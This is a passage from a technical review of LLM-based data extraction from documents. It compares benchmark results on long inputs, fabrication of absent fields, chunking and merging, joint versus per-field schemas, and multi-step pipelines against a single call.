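| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 / 85.8 / 37.7 | 7.0 / 13.8 / 71.6 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 / 83.2 / 57.1 | 17.6 / 10.5 / 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5 / 63.9 / 61.6 | 28.7 / 38.8 / 43.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 / 38.4 / not tested | 41.7 / 53.9 / not tested |
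| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 / 28.6 / not tested | 47.5 / 28.3 / not tested |

Roig tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 25 of them were less accurate at the longer length. The median drop was 10.4 points, and drops ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.2 1B gained 3.8 points, but it was wrong more than 70% of the time at both lengths, and Roig attributes the gain to noise.

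The fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models. The published scores suggest that this was a small part of the loss in accuracy for most models, although Roig writes that it drives much of the loss. Probe questions seem to have been about a third of the test, judging by how the separate scores combine, so the median rise in fabrication of 2.7 points lowers overall accuracy by about one point. For Qwen3 Coder 480B, which lost 19.5 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, aggregation questions account for more than half of the loss and fabrication for about a quarter. Extraction seldom requires totals across many documents, so the 10.4-point drop probably overstates the harm to extraction. In the Balzac test, too, the two models that length hurt most had a larger increase in missed facts than in fabrications.

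At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models that Roig tested kept its fabrication rate below 10%. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 13.8% at 128,000 tokens to 71.6%, and the performance of GLM 4.7, which had lost the least accuracy at 128,000, also collapsed. A model that does well at one length may therefore do badly at a greater one, even within the developer's advertised limit.

Some models also began to repeat themselves endlessly. At 128,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, this ruined 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1. Engineers often choose zero for extraction because it makes the output more consistent.

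In RIKER, longer inputs contain more documents built from the same templates, and so more facts that resemble the right one. The result applies most directly to putting a batch of contracts or papers into one call, where the obvious remedy is to send one document at a time. Changing the model can reduce fabrication more than shortening the input. Cutting Llama 3.3 70B's input from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered its fabrication rate from 54% to 42%, but DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on only 8% of the probes with the full 128,000 tokens. Roig tested only open models, all from 2025 or earlier.

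### Length without distraction

Extra text might do harm because it contains misleading facts, or because it is long. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in maths, general knowledge and programming, put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the gap with up to 30,000 tokens of other material. The filler was essays, blank space, or text that the software hid from the model. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

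Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Blank space and hidden text each roughly halved its score on the simple task of adding up three numbers from a list of 50. Accuracy still dropped when the facts were moved next to the question, so the distance between them can't be the whole explanation.

Larger closed models did better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly with 30,000 tokens of blank space, though they lost a few points on some other tasks. The published figures for Claude are hard to interpret because they include the same row of numbers for two different tasks, which looks like a copying error.

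Du and colleagues did not test extraction, and all their models are now old. But their results suggest that longer text does less harm when the model only has to copy a value than when it has to work one out. In the trial example, the model can copy the number of patients randomised, 120. If the report gave only that number and the 111 who completed treatment, the model would have to subtract to find the 9 lost to follow-up.

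Du and colleagues have the model first recite the relevant passages, then answer from those passages alone in a new call. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral 7B's score on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. On questions about collections of documents, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points. The method depends on the model reciting the right passages. Smaller models missed passages on the document questions and scored lower than with a single call, so Du and colleagues left those results out.

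### Missing lines and missing fields

Another test suggests that models are poor at noticing missing text, even in short documents. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and the whole input averaged 5,000 tokens.

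The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the code. When Fu and colleagues added lines to the poems instead of removing them, the three models they tried found nearly all of the additions. Length made the task harder mainly for poems, and was only weakly related to scores on numbers and code.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it writes. A removed line leaves no token for the model to attend to. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

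AbsenceBench tests a different task from noticing an absent field. It gives the model the original text, so the missing lines are in the input, and the difficulty is in comparing two long texts. In extraction there is no complete original. The form names a field, and the model has to search the document and conclude that nothing matches. That may be easier, because the field's name tells the model what to look for. AbsenceBench scores therefore don't show how often a model will return a correct null.

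The test is closer to checking a finished extraction for omissions, where a model compares a long table in a report with the rows already extracted from it. The low scores are a reason to doubt a model's assessment that an extracted list is complete, although newer models may do better.

### Truncation

The simplest way to shorten a document is truncation, which keeps the beginning and discards the rest. A published exchange about one clinical tool shows how a test can miss the harm this does. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) tested software that helps reviewers of research on emerging infections. A letter to the journal, *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O'Horo, 2026), points out that the software gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of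 each paper, or roughly 2,500 tokens.

Challener and O'Horo rebuilt the process for the four papers in the published data and found that the model received between 19% and 30% of each one. Two were narrative reviews with no results section. The other two were original studies, and the text was cut off partway through the results in one and at the heading of the first table in the other. The trial still reported 100% accuracy.

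Both can be true because a reader could fill in all seven fields of the form, such as theme, place and a short summary, from the abstract. Truncation did no visible harm because no field required the discarded text. A form for a systematic review would also require details such as the size of an effect and the number of patients in each group, so the same cut would cause omissions and might lead the model to guess.

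Challener and O'Horo recommend choosing the appropriate sections when a paper must be cut. Recording how much of each document the model received would also help, because the output doesn't show whether text was cut.

### Choosing sections and retrieving passages

Many documents put certain facts in predictable places. A trial report usually describes allocation concealment in its methods section, so a program could send only that section to the model. *HALO* (Chunduri, Romero and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 100 questions about company filings that averaged 193,000 tokens. An instruction to look only in tables cut the text from about 200,000 tokens to 50,000. More specific instructions, such as one naming the table of earnings per share, removed up to 98% of the text.

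When Chunduri and colleagues deliberately told the system to look in the wrong part of the filing, for example in the prose when the answer was in a table, Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell to 14%, compared with 57% with no instructions. Accuracy recovered to 55% when they added a safeguard that starts again with the full document if the model finds no answer in any of the remaining passages. The safeguard failed to trigger in about a fifth of cases, because the remaining text contained something similar and the model gave a confident wrong answer. It would never trigger for a model that always fills the field, because it depends on null answers.

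Retrieval chooses the text by its content. The usual steps are:

1. A program splits the document into passages.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, processes each passage.
3. The same model processes the question or the description of the field.
4. The program sends the passages with the most similar numbers to the language model.

Sharma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-driven Analysis of General Coordinates Network (GCN) Circulars*, used retrieval to stop fabrication. The circulars are short messages in which astronomers report observations, and the team wanted to extract the redshifts of gamma-ray bursts, which indicate their distance. The small model, Mistral 7B, invented redshifts for circulars that gave none, particularly when the text contained the word "redshift" or the letter "z".

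They therefore sent the model only the circulars that probably reported a redshift. A keyword search of the subject lines found most of them, and an embedding search of the remaining circulars added others. Together the searches found 96.8% of the circulars with a redshift, and the model's accuracy on such circulars was 97.2%. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 94% of the redshifts would be found and extracted correctly. No prompt can recover the 3.2% that the searches missed, because the model never sees those circulars.

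The filter also can't remove every misleading document. A circular with "redshift" in its subject line would pass the keyword search even if the astronomers had failed to measure one.

Retrieval is particularly weak when a field is absent from the document. A program that always returns the ten most similar passages will return ten even if none contains the answer, and they will be the ones that look most like an answer. Sharma and colleagues' embedding search instead set a minimum similarity, so it could return nothing. Retrieval can also rank the wrong passage first when the field is present. In an example from Chunduri and colleagues, the question asked for a company's diluted earnings figures, which allow for shares the company may yet issue, but retrieval ranked the basic figures higher.

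### Reading every chunk and merging the answers

The remaining option is to keep the whole document. A program splits it into chunks, asks the model to fill in the form from each chunk separately, and merges the answers. Each call is short, and the model still reads all the text. But even when the document states a field's value, most chunks don't contain it.

Suppose a model fabricates a value for 2% of chunks that lack the answer, and a document has twenty chunks, none of which contains it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false value is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. With fifty chunks it is 64%. To keep the chance at 2% for a twenty-chunk document, the model could fabricate on no more than 0.1% of chunks.

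The merging rule determines how much of this reaches the final record. The table assumes twenty chunks, a 2% fabrication rate, and a model that always returns the right value from the chunk that contains it. In the last column, one chunk states the value, and that chunk is equally likely to be any of the twenty.

| Merging rule | Document doesn't state the value | One chunk states the value |
|---|---|---|
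| Keep the first value found | 33% fabrication | 17% wrong value |
| Keep the most common answer, counting nulls | almost no fabrication | almost always an omission |
| Keep a value only if two chunks return it | at most 6% fabrication | almost always an omission |
| Keep a lone value and send conflicts to a person | 27% fabrication, 6% to a person | 68% correct, 32% to a person |

Majority voting across chunks works badly when only one chunk contains the answer. If the other nineteen correctly return null, the majority result is null and the answer is lost. If one call fails and the rest return null, the result for the whole document is unknown.

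Real errors are not independent. Chunks full of dates are more likely to produce a false start date, so the false values would be concentrated in fewer documents. This would lower the 33%, but it would also make two chunks more likely to agree on the same wrong date.

Estimates from RIKER's figures show that a lower fabrication rate per call doesn't imply a lower rate per document. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 6.35% of the probes at 32,000 tokens and on 7.71% at 128,000. If an engineer split the longer input into four and kept any value that came back, the rate would be 1 − 0.9365⁴, or 23%, which is three times the rate of a single call. By the same calculation, the single call would have the lower rate for all 26 models, although only just for GLM 4.5 Air. Splitting would help where a model's fabrication rate rises sharply with input length. GLM 4.6 would fabricate about 40% of the time over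 seven calls of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 72% in one call of 200,000. Roig did not test splitting, so these estimates assume that errors are independent.

### Last year's figure for this year's

When a model extracts a false value from a chunk, the value is often in the text but answers a different question. Chunduri and colleagues give the example of a question about earnings in 2022–23 and a chunk that contains a table for 2021–22. The model answers from that table. With the whole filing in a single call, it could at least compare the two tables, but the chunk contains only the wrong one.

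Their system, Halo, uses rules that the user writes along with the question, for instance "look in tables, ignore legal disclaimers, report diluted earnings, not basic". It applies them in stages:

1. A language model sorts the user's instructions into where to look, what to ignore and how to recognise the right answer.
2. A program removes the parts of the document where the answer shouldn't be, splits the rest into chunks of about 4,000 tokens and picks the ten most similar to the question.
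3. A small, cheap model discards chunks that match the "ignore" instructions.
4. The main model answers the question from each remaining chunk separately.
5. A program ranks the answers. An answer gains points for similarity to what the user wants ("diluted") and loses points for similarity to what the user rules out ("basic").

The table shows the share of the 100 questions about company filings that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly.

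| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Whole document in one call | 70% |
| Every chunk separately, with a manager model to merge the answers | 66% |
| Ten chunks separately, without the user's rules | 66% |
| Ten chunks, with rules on where to look | 69% |
| Ten chunks, with rules on what to ignore | 65% |
| Ten chunks, with rules for ranking the answers | 71% |
| Ten chunks, with all three kinds of rule | 74% |

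Both methods that split the document without the user's rules were slightly less accurate than the single call. The manager model often had the right answer among its candidates but didn't pick it, so merging caused many of the errors. Ranking by the user's rules was the most useful addition. The differences are small for 100 questions, and the gap between 70% and 74% could easily be chance. The full system was also up to 4.8 times cheaper than sending the whole document.

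Halo's rules may be better than those a real user would write. Chunduri and colleagues wrote them after inspecting the questions and the documents, and for the company filings they used notes on where each answer was. One rule warned against confusing Citi's share return with that of the S&P 500. Adding the same hints to the single-call method's prompt made its results slightly worse with Qwen, so how the system applies the rules seems to matter. But one extraction schema has to serve thousands of documents, and nobody can write a separate warning for each.

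A schema can still include part of this remedy by requiring each call to return the year, the patient group or the column heading along with the number. A program can then reject a 2021–22 figure before merging. The ranking in Halo also needs such labels, since a bare number does not resemble "diluted" or "basic".

Whether these methods are worth using depends on document length. On 90 yes/no questions about research papers that averaged 7,000 tokens, the single call, retrieval, chunks with a manager and Halo all scored 64% with Qwen3 30B. Splitting an ordinary trial report is therefore unlikely to improve accuracy much. Halo's questions about filings all had answers, so the study doesn't show how the methods compare on absent fields.

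### Long documents and lost records

The case for splitting is much stronger when the form asks for a long list. Zhang and colleagues report results by document length for their ExtractBench (not the one by Ferguson and colleagues). Zhang's benchmark has 252 documents of up to 10 pages, 98 of 11 to 50 pages and 20 longer ones. The table gives F1 for each group, and precision (the share of returned values that are right) and recall (the share of expected values that the system returned) for the longest documents.

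| System | Up to 10 pages | 11–50 pages | Over 50 pages | Precision, over 50 | Recall, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, one call | 77.4 | 76.4 | 35.8 | 71.2 | 33.7 |
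| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one call | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 83.7 | 26.5 |

On the longest documents, about 84% of the values Gemini returned were correct, but it returned only about 27% of the values it should have. The main failure was omitting whole records, rather than inventing or misreading values. On the twelve documents with tables longer than a thousand rows, Gemini scored 1.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano scored 7.2.

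Long outputs probably hurt extraction as much as long inputs do. One list of creditors in the benchmark runs to 114 pages and contains 86,242 values, and even a model that reads it perfectly has to write them all. If each call covered only a few pages, both its input and its output would be short. Chunking is also much less risky for lists than for documents with few relevant pages, because nearly every page of a list contains rows to extract, so few chunks would have none. The main risks are at chunk boundaries, where a row may run over a page break or a column heading may appear only on an earlier page. If the chunks overlap, the program also has to remove duplicate rows.

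Zhang and colleagues say the systems fail because they can't work through a long document in stages. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex can open part of a file, write a script to read a table and check the result. But the benchmark compares complete products with different models and methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

The long group also has only 20 documents, so each counts for 5 points. A document scores zero if the system returns nothing. Extend Max Context, another commercial product, had a precision of 51.2 and a recall of 51.5 on this group, which probably means that it failed completely on about half the documents. Gemini's precision was 83.7, so it scored zero on at most three documents, and refusals can't explain its result.

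LlamaExtract ranks first overall and on the longest documents, but it is a product of Zhang and colleagues' own company, so the ranking warrants caution. The drop in the single-call models' performance is easier to trust because it is very large and rival products such as Reducto and Claude Code avoided it.

Avoiding the collapse costs money. On the longest documents, Gemini cost 0.24 cents per page, Claude Code 3.4 cents, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus 7.5 cents and Reducto 50.6 cents. The extra expense is easier to justify for lists than for a few facts in a long document. On the tasks that Zhang and colleagues label "needle-in-haystack", which typically ask for about 35 values from a 25-page document, Gemini scored 87.9 in a single call, Claude Code 89.1 and LlamaExtract Agentic Plus 93.6.

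## Is it better to ask for one field at a time or for the whole record?

When a form is short and its fields are related, one call for the whole record usually does better than one call per field. Splitting makes the most sense for forms with hundreds of fields, where a single call may return nothing usable. The evidence for splitting these forms is indirect, because it shows that single calls can fail on them but not that split calls succeed.

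### Full attention or shared clues

With one call per field, the model follows a single definition and writes only a few tokens, so it is unlikely to skip a field or run out of space. An error in one field also doesn't carry over to the others. In a joint call, the model reads its earlier answers as it writes later ones, so a wrong value can cause errors in later fields. In the trial example, if it enters the 111 patients who completed treatment as the number randomised, it may then conclude that nobody was lost to follow-up.

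The argument for a joint call relies on the same mechanism. The numbers randomised, lost to follow-up and completing treatment have to add up. In a joint call, entering 120 as the number randomised can make the model less likely to enter it again in the next field, whereas three separate calls could all return 120.

A joint call also keeps values attached to the right item. If a trial tested three doses, a list of doses from one call and a list of death rates from another do not show which rate belongs to which dose.

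### Receipts and forms

In *Joint Extraction Matters*, Loem and Hosaka (2025) tested three models on images of receipts and forms, asking either one question per field or one question that named all the fields. A document counted as correct only if every field was right. Each cell gives the percentage of correct documents with separate questions, then with a joint one.

| Documents | Qwen2-VL 2B | Llama 3.2 11B | GPT-4o |
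|---|---|---|---|
| CORD receipts: payment details | 77 → 83 | 40 → 71 | 96 → 98 |
| SROIE receipts: company, address, date, total | 94 → 95 | 81 → 83 | 97 → 98 |
| FUNSD forms: sender, title, date and others | 57 → 71 | 73 → 79 | 79 → 97 |

The joint question did better in all nine comparisons, though some gains were tiny. GPT-4o's improvement on the CORD receipts was two receipts out of 100.

The fields that gained most were numbers that are easy to confuse with one another. On the CORD receipts, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 93% for the cash paid, from 60% to 81% for the quantity and from 65% to 79% for the tax. On the SROIE receipts, where fields such as the address and the date are hard to confuse, no field gained more than a point, and Llama's accuracy on addresses fell from 98% to 95%.

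Asking separate questions can lead the model to put a value from the document in the wrong field. One receipt had a subtotal of 43.636, tax of 4.364, a total of 48.000 and a cash payment of 50.000. When the model answered one question at a time, it gave 43.636 as the subtotal, the total and the cash payment. When it was asked for all the fields together, it got them all right.

Loem and Hosaka then tested whether the fields have to be related. They measured how well two fields predict a third across the training receipts. For example, subtotal and total predict the tax almost perfectly, while the change given and the number of menu items hardly predict it. The table gives the accuracy for one field when the model was asked for it alone, with two fields that predict it, and with two that don't.

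| Field | Model | Alone | With related fields | With unrelated fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Llama | 60% | 80% | 59% |
| Tax | Qwen | 69% | 80% | 68% |
| Cash paid | Llama | 72% | 81% | 69% |
| Cash paid | Qwen | 71% | 86% | 60% |
| Change given | Llama | 84% | 90% | 82% |
| Change given | Qwen | 83% | 92% | 84% |

Asking for related fields together helped every time. Adding unrelated fields made little difference, except that Qwen scored 11 points lower on the cash paid. A joint call therefore helps because the fields constrain one another, and adding fields just to make the form more complete can do harm.

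Some of the benefit may come from arithmetic rather than reading. In a joint call, Llama multiplied a total of 51,300 by a tax rate of 10% to get a tax of 5,130. This is wrong if the total includes the tax, as it does on the receipt above, where the tax is 10% of the subtotal. If a receipt doesn't print the amount of tax, the same clues that help a model choose between printed numbers can lead it to calculate the tax, which is a fabrication unless the schema allows calculation.

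### Short forms leave little to gain

Those three models are old, and newer ones rarely need help with a short form. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) had 20 models each fill in 1,777 one-page US government forms, with a median of 11 fields, using one call per form. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of the fields exactly right, and Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, got 96.6%. Barzelay and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of the answer key is wrong, so separate calls could hardly improve on the best score.

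The attention argument holds for very small models. H2O's 800-million-parameter Mississippi model was 2.1 times as accurate on the first quarter of the schema's fields as on the last quarter, and the 2-billion-parameter version was 1.4 times as accurate. Their main error was leaving fields empty (52% of fields in the smaller version and 27% in the larger) rather than fabricating values. Shorter forms would probably help, but so would a slightly larger model.

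Some failures on a joint form come from how the schema is written. Many software libraries define a group of fields, such as an address, once and then refer back to it. Given schemas written this way, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL often wrapped its answers in pieces of the schema and scored 27.4%. When Barzelay and colleagues wrote out each group wherever it was used, the model scored 91.8%. This change is easy to make, so it is worth trying before splitting the form.

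### A form with 369 fields

Ferguson and colleagues tested much larger forms in ExtractBench, which has 35 PDFs and 12,867 values to extract. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each received the whole PDF and the whole schema. A reply counted as valid if a program could read it and it followed the schema, whether or not the values were right.

| Documents | Fields in the schema | Expected output, in tokens | Valid replies |
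|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3,400 | 90% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 900 | 67% |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,400 | 39% |
| CVs | 31 | 3,200 | 62% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 24,400 | 0% |

None of the 42 attempts at the company reports produced a valid reply. The number of fields is only part of the reason. The schema for research papers has 16 fields, but one is a list of references that can run to more than 100 entries, and most replies for these papers also failed. The credit agreements average 137 pages, but the only failures on them came from the Claude models, which did not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. The length of the output therefore seems to matter more than the length of the document.

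The 0% may also understate how well the models extract data. In 20 of the 42 failures, the reply had a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON forbids but a short program can remove. Ferguson and colleagues did not repair these replies and score their contents, so their accuracy is unknown. Another 19 replies were empty and could not be repaired.

Constrained decoding, which should prevent stray commas, did not help with the company reports either. Their share of valid replies stayed at 0%, and the share across all documents fell from 51% to 37%. Most of that fall came from the CVs, because all three companies' systems rejected the CV schema.

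Financial reports are the strongest case for splitting a form. They already have sections, such as the balance sheet and the cash flow statement. Ten calls of about 37 fields would each be close in size to the CV schema, on which most replies were valid. But Ferguson and colleagues leave splitting to future work, so its accuracy on these reports is unknown.

Some newer systems can fill in wide forms without splitting them. The other ExtractBench, by Zhang and colleagues, includes 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields. Seven of the 14 systems scored below 50 on them, largely because they rejected the schema or returned nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing even for a 152-field tax form. But Qwen3.6 35B, an open model, scored 87.8 in a single call, and the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 90.3. These forms may be easier than the company reports, because many of their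 fields are blank and a null takes little space to write. The limit on width depends on the provider's software as well as the model, so an engineer should test the actual schema before deciding to split it.

### Finding records and filling them in

Splitting the task can also help with one part of it and appear to hurt another. In *RegExtract*, Circi, Lionti and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read 20 US state documents containing 46 regulations on PFAS, a large group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. For each regulation, the model had to extract eight values, such as the products covered and any exceptions, and give the provenance of each value, meaning the passage that supports it. It also had to extract six facts about each document as a whole, such as its title.

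Circi and colleagues compared using a single call for everything with two ways of splitting the work. One extracted the values, then found their provenance in another call. The other used one call for facts about the document and another for the regulations.

| Method | Usable replies | Regulations found | Record matching (F1) | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call for everything | 19 of 20 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
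| Values, then provenance | 18 of 20 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Document facts and regulations apart | 16 of 20 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The model found more of the regulations when it extracted values before provenance, but the value score fell from 0.71 to 0.67. The value score covers only the regulations that the model found, so it can fall when the model also finds difficult ones, even if it fills in every regulation as well as before.

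Multiplying the share of regulations found by the value score gives a rough combined score of 0.59 for the single call, 0.61 for values first and 0.68 for the third method. These figures leave out documents where the model's reply was unusable. If those documents count as zero, all three methods score 0.55 or 0.56. With only 20 documents, there is no clear winner, although the third method would lead if a retry could recover its four failed replies.

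Circi and colleagues also asked for the six document facts one at a time. This helped with a few, such as the document's legal status, but did not clearly improve results overall, because most fields needed context from the rest of the document. Adding worked examples for each field helped more, raising the value score for regulations to 0.74.

They then shortened the documents, either by having a language model pick out the relevant parts or by retrieval. The value scores were 0.71 and 0.70, slightly below the 0.74 for full text. Scores fell more for facts outside the main provisions. The model gave the right reference number for 53% of the full documents, but for only 26% after retrieval. A filter that looks for text about PFAS is unlikely to keep a bill number on the first page.

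### Linked records

Many forms need linked values, such as a risk factor, the disease it predicts and the strength of the association. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and four open models 52 papers from five scientific disciplines and asked for single fields and for linked groups of two to five fields. Average F1 scores fell from 65.5 for single fields to 42.7 for linked groups on descriptions of the study, and from 64.0 to 42.5 on its variables and results.

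Part of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities, because a group counts as correct only if every part is right. Two independent fields that are each right 65% of the time are both right only 42% of the time. The scores for individual questions, averaged here over the five models, show which questions account for the rest of the difficulty.

| Requested | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Country | 83 |
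| Sample size | 75 |
| Study population | 41 |
| Population, country and sample size together | 42 |
| Predictor variables | 57 |
| Outcome variables | 66 |
| Each predictor with its outcome | 42 |
| The same pair with method, conditions and effect size | 30 |

On descriptions of the study, the models scored 41 for the population alone and 42 for all three facts together, so linking the facts is not the main problem. The models often described the population in less detail than the answer key did, and accepting such answers raised the score for linked descriptions from 42.7 to 71.3.

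The same leniency raised the score for linked variables only from 42.5 to 47.2, so the models were missing links or getting them wrong. The nine medical papers report 328 effect sizes for 49 variables. Readers can learn very little from a list of the variables about which pairs the researchers tested, and they can't use an effect size without knowing its pair.

The higher single-field scores don't show that separate calls would solve the problem, because finding all the predictors is easier than finding each predictor with its outcome. If one call returned the predictors and another the outcomes, a later step would still have to match them, without the tables and sentences that show which go together.

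Tan and colleagues tested splitting the work by paper rather than by field. With one paper per call instead of about ten, the average score for linked variables rose from 38.1 to 48.3. Each call still asked for the whole linked group. For single descriptive fields, the score fell from 69.6 to 63.0, but most of the drop came from one model, MiniMax-M2.5, whose results varied widely between runs.

### Where to cut the form

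Fields belong in the same call if one helps the model identify another, as with the amounts on a receipt, or if they describe the same item, as with a dose and the death rate at that dose. A form that fits comfortably in one reply doesn't need to be split unless the model is very small.

Splitting the record into several calls makes sense when the software rejects the schema, when replies come back empty or cut off, or when accuracy falls towards the end of the form. Fields that constrain one another should stay in the same call. In the trial form, the patient numbers would stay together, while the funding source could go in another call. Long lists are safer to divide by page or record than by column, so that each row stays whole.

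Asking for fields in groups also costs less than asking for them one at a time. Every call has to include the document again, but at the prices Zhang and colleagues list for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, text that the company's system has recently processed and stored costs a tenth of the normal rate. If every call after the first gets this discount, the input for ten calls on the same document costs about 1.9 times as much as the input for one call. With a separate call for each of 369 fields, it would cost about 38 times as much.

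It is still unknown how asking for one field at a time affects fabrication in the strict sense, meaning values given for fields that are absent from the document. The receipt study shows that separate calls can produce more misplaced values, but neither it nor the PFAS study reports how often each method fabricated values.

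## Do separate steps for finding, extracting and checking beat a single pass?

Separate steps usually don't beat a single pass if the document and the completed form both fit comfortably in one call. In two recent comparisons on scientific papers, a single call with the whole paper did better than almost every pipeline of separate steps, mainly because the pipelines lost facts that the papers stated. Separate steps have helped when a system reads one sentence at a time, when an older model skips fields, and when the answer is too long for one reply.

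### ChatExtract

ChatExtract is an early design that combines short passages, permission to say that something is missing, and follow-up questions that invite doubt. Polak and Morgan released a first version in March 2023, and Polak and Morgan (2024) published the full account as *Extracting accurate materials data from research papers with conversational language models*. It collects sets of three items (a material, a value and a unit), such as the bulk modulus of a metal, which measures its resistance to compression. It works in these steps:

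1. A program removes the formatting from the papers and splits them into sentences.
2. The model judges whether each sentence gives a value for the property. Only about one sentence in 100 does, even in papers that a keyword search has picked out.
3. The program joins each accepted sentence to the paper's title and the preceding sentence, which usually name the material.
4. The model decides whether this passage gives one value or several.
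5. If there is one value, the model answers separate questions about the value, the unit and the material. Each question allows the answer that the text doesn't say, and any such answer discards the passage.
6. If there are several values, the model puts them in a table and then answers yes/no questions about each entry. The questions suggest that the table may contain mistakes, and a "no" discards the sentence.

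The questions about a passage form one conversation, so the model has access to its earlier answers. Each prompt also repeats the passage, because the model attends less to details as a conversation grows.

Polak and Morgan tested this on 100 sentences that contained 179 bulk modulus values and 1,912 sentences that contained numbers but no bulk modulus.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
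| GPT-4 | full method | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4 | no follow-up questions | 42.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | full method | 70.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | no follow-up questions | 26.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | new conversation for each question | 70.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | full method | 61.5% | 62.9% |

These percentages imply that GPT-4 returned about 177 correct values and 237 false ones without the follow-up questions, and about 157 correct and 16 false with them. The questions removed about eleven false values for every correct one. Nearly all the false values came from sentences with nothing to extract. Some were probably values of other properties, which papers on bulk modulus often report in the same units.

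The test shows that checking helps a system that reads one sentence at a time, but it did not include a single call with the whole paper. About 95% of the test sentences contained no value to find, so the model had far more chances to return a false value than it would have in a single call. Splitting a document into chunks also adds such chances.

The method was less accurate when Polak and Morgan used it on a real task, collecting critical cooling rates (the slowest cooling that still produces a glass) from 684 papers about metallic glasses. It returned 634 values, with a precision of 76.9% and a recall of 63.1% against a hand-made database. Many errors involved ranges of values or vaguely named groups of materials. For exact values of identifiable materials, precision was about 92% and recall about 84%.

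Short passages also limit what the method can find. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* warns that methods built for short clusters of sentences tend to miss a lot of data. Polak and Morgan had considered longer passages but found that the small gain in recall did not justify the loss of precision.

Newer models may do some of this checking themselves. In *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025), letting Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 reason more before answering helped considerably with a basic prompt but not with a carefully optimized one. According to the same study, models with stronger reasoning may read too much into indirect evidence, so a check against the text may still be useful.

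### One pass against four pipelines

The most thorough comparison is in CroissantMiner, by Arda and colleagues. Its form has ten core fields and 20 on responsible use, many of which need a sentence or a paragraph. The test set is 88 of the 102 human-checked papers, which lack values for 27.7% of the fields.

In the single pass, one call received the text of the whole paper, a definition of every field, and instructions to use only the paper and return null if it did not give the information. Arda and colleagues compared this with four pipelines:

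- **ReAct agent:** The model chooses its own next step, such as searching the paper or checking a web address. It receives the full paper at every turn and usually takes four or five turns.
- **Parallel specialists:** Five calls each read the whole paper and fill in one group of related fields. Each call then gets a second request for the fields it left empty.
- **Triage and critique:** A cheap call predicts from the section headings which groups of fields the paper covers. The main call reads the whole paper and gives a quotation for each value, and a further call asks again about likely omissions. A program then deletes long answers whose quotations are not in the paper.
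- **Locator-extractor:** One call uses the section headings to select passages for each group of fields. Five more calls extract values from those passages alone, and a final step checks the output and tries to fill the gaps.

The table gives each method's score, where 1 is perfect, and its cost as a multiple of a single pass with the same model.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
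|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.709 | 0.665 | 0.590 |
| ReAct agent | 0.652 (2.1×) | 0.631 (5.8×) | 0.582 (4.2×) |
| Parallel specialists | 0.647 (5.7×) | 0.589 (5.7×) | 0.539 (7.8×) |
| Triage and critique | 0.624 (1.7×) | 0.557 (1.7×) | 0.436 (1.9×) |
| Locator-extractor | 0.566 (1.5×) | 0.502 (1.2×) | 0.448 (1.2×) |

The single pass won all twelve comparisons, although its lead over the ReAct agent with Gemini was only 0.008. The locator-extractor, the only pipeline that extracted from selected passages, did worst with Claude and GPT-5.4 and second worst with Gemini.

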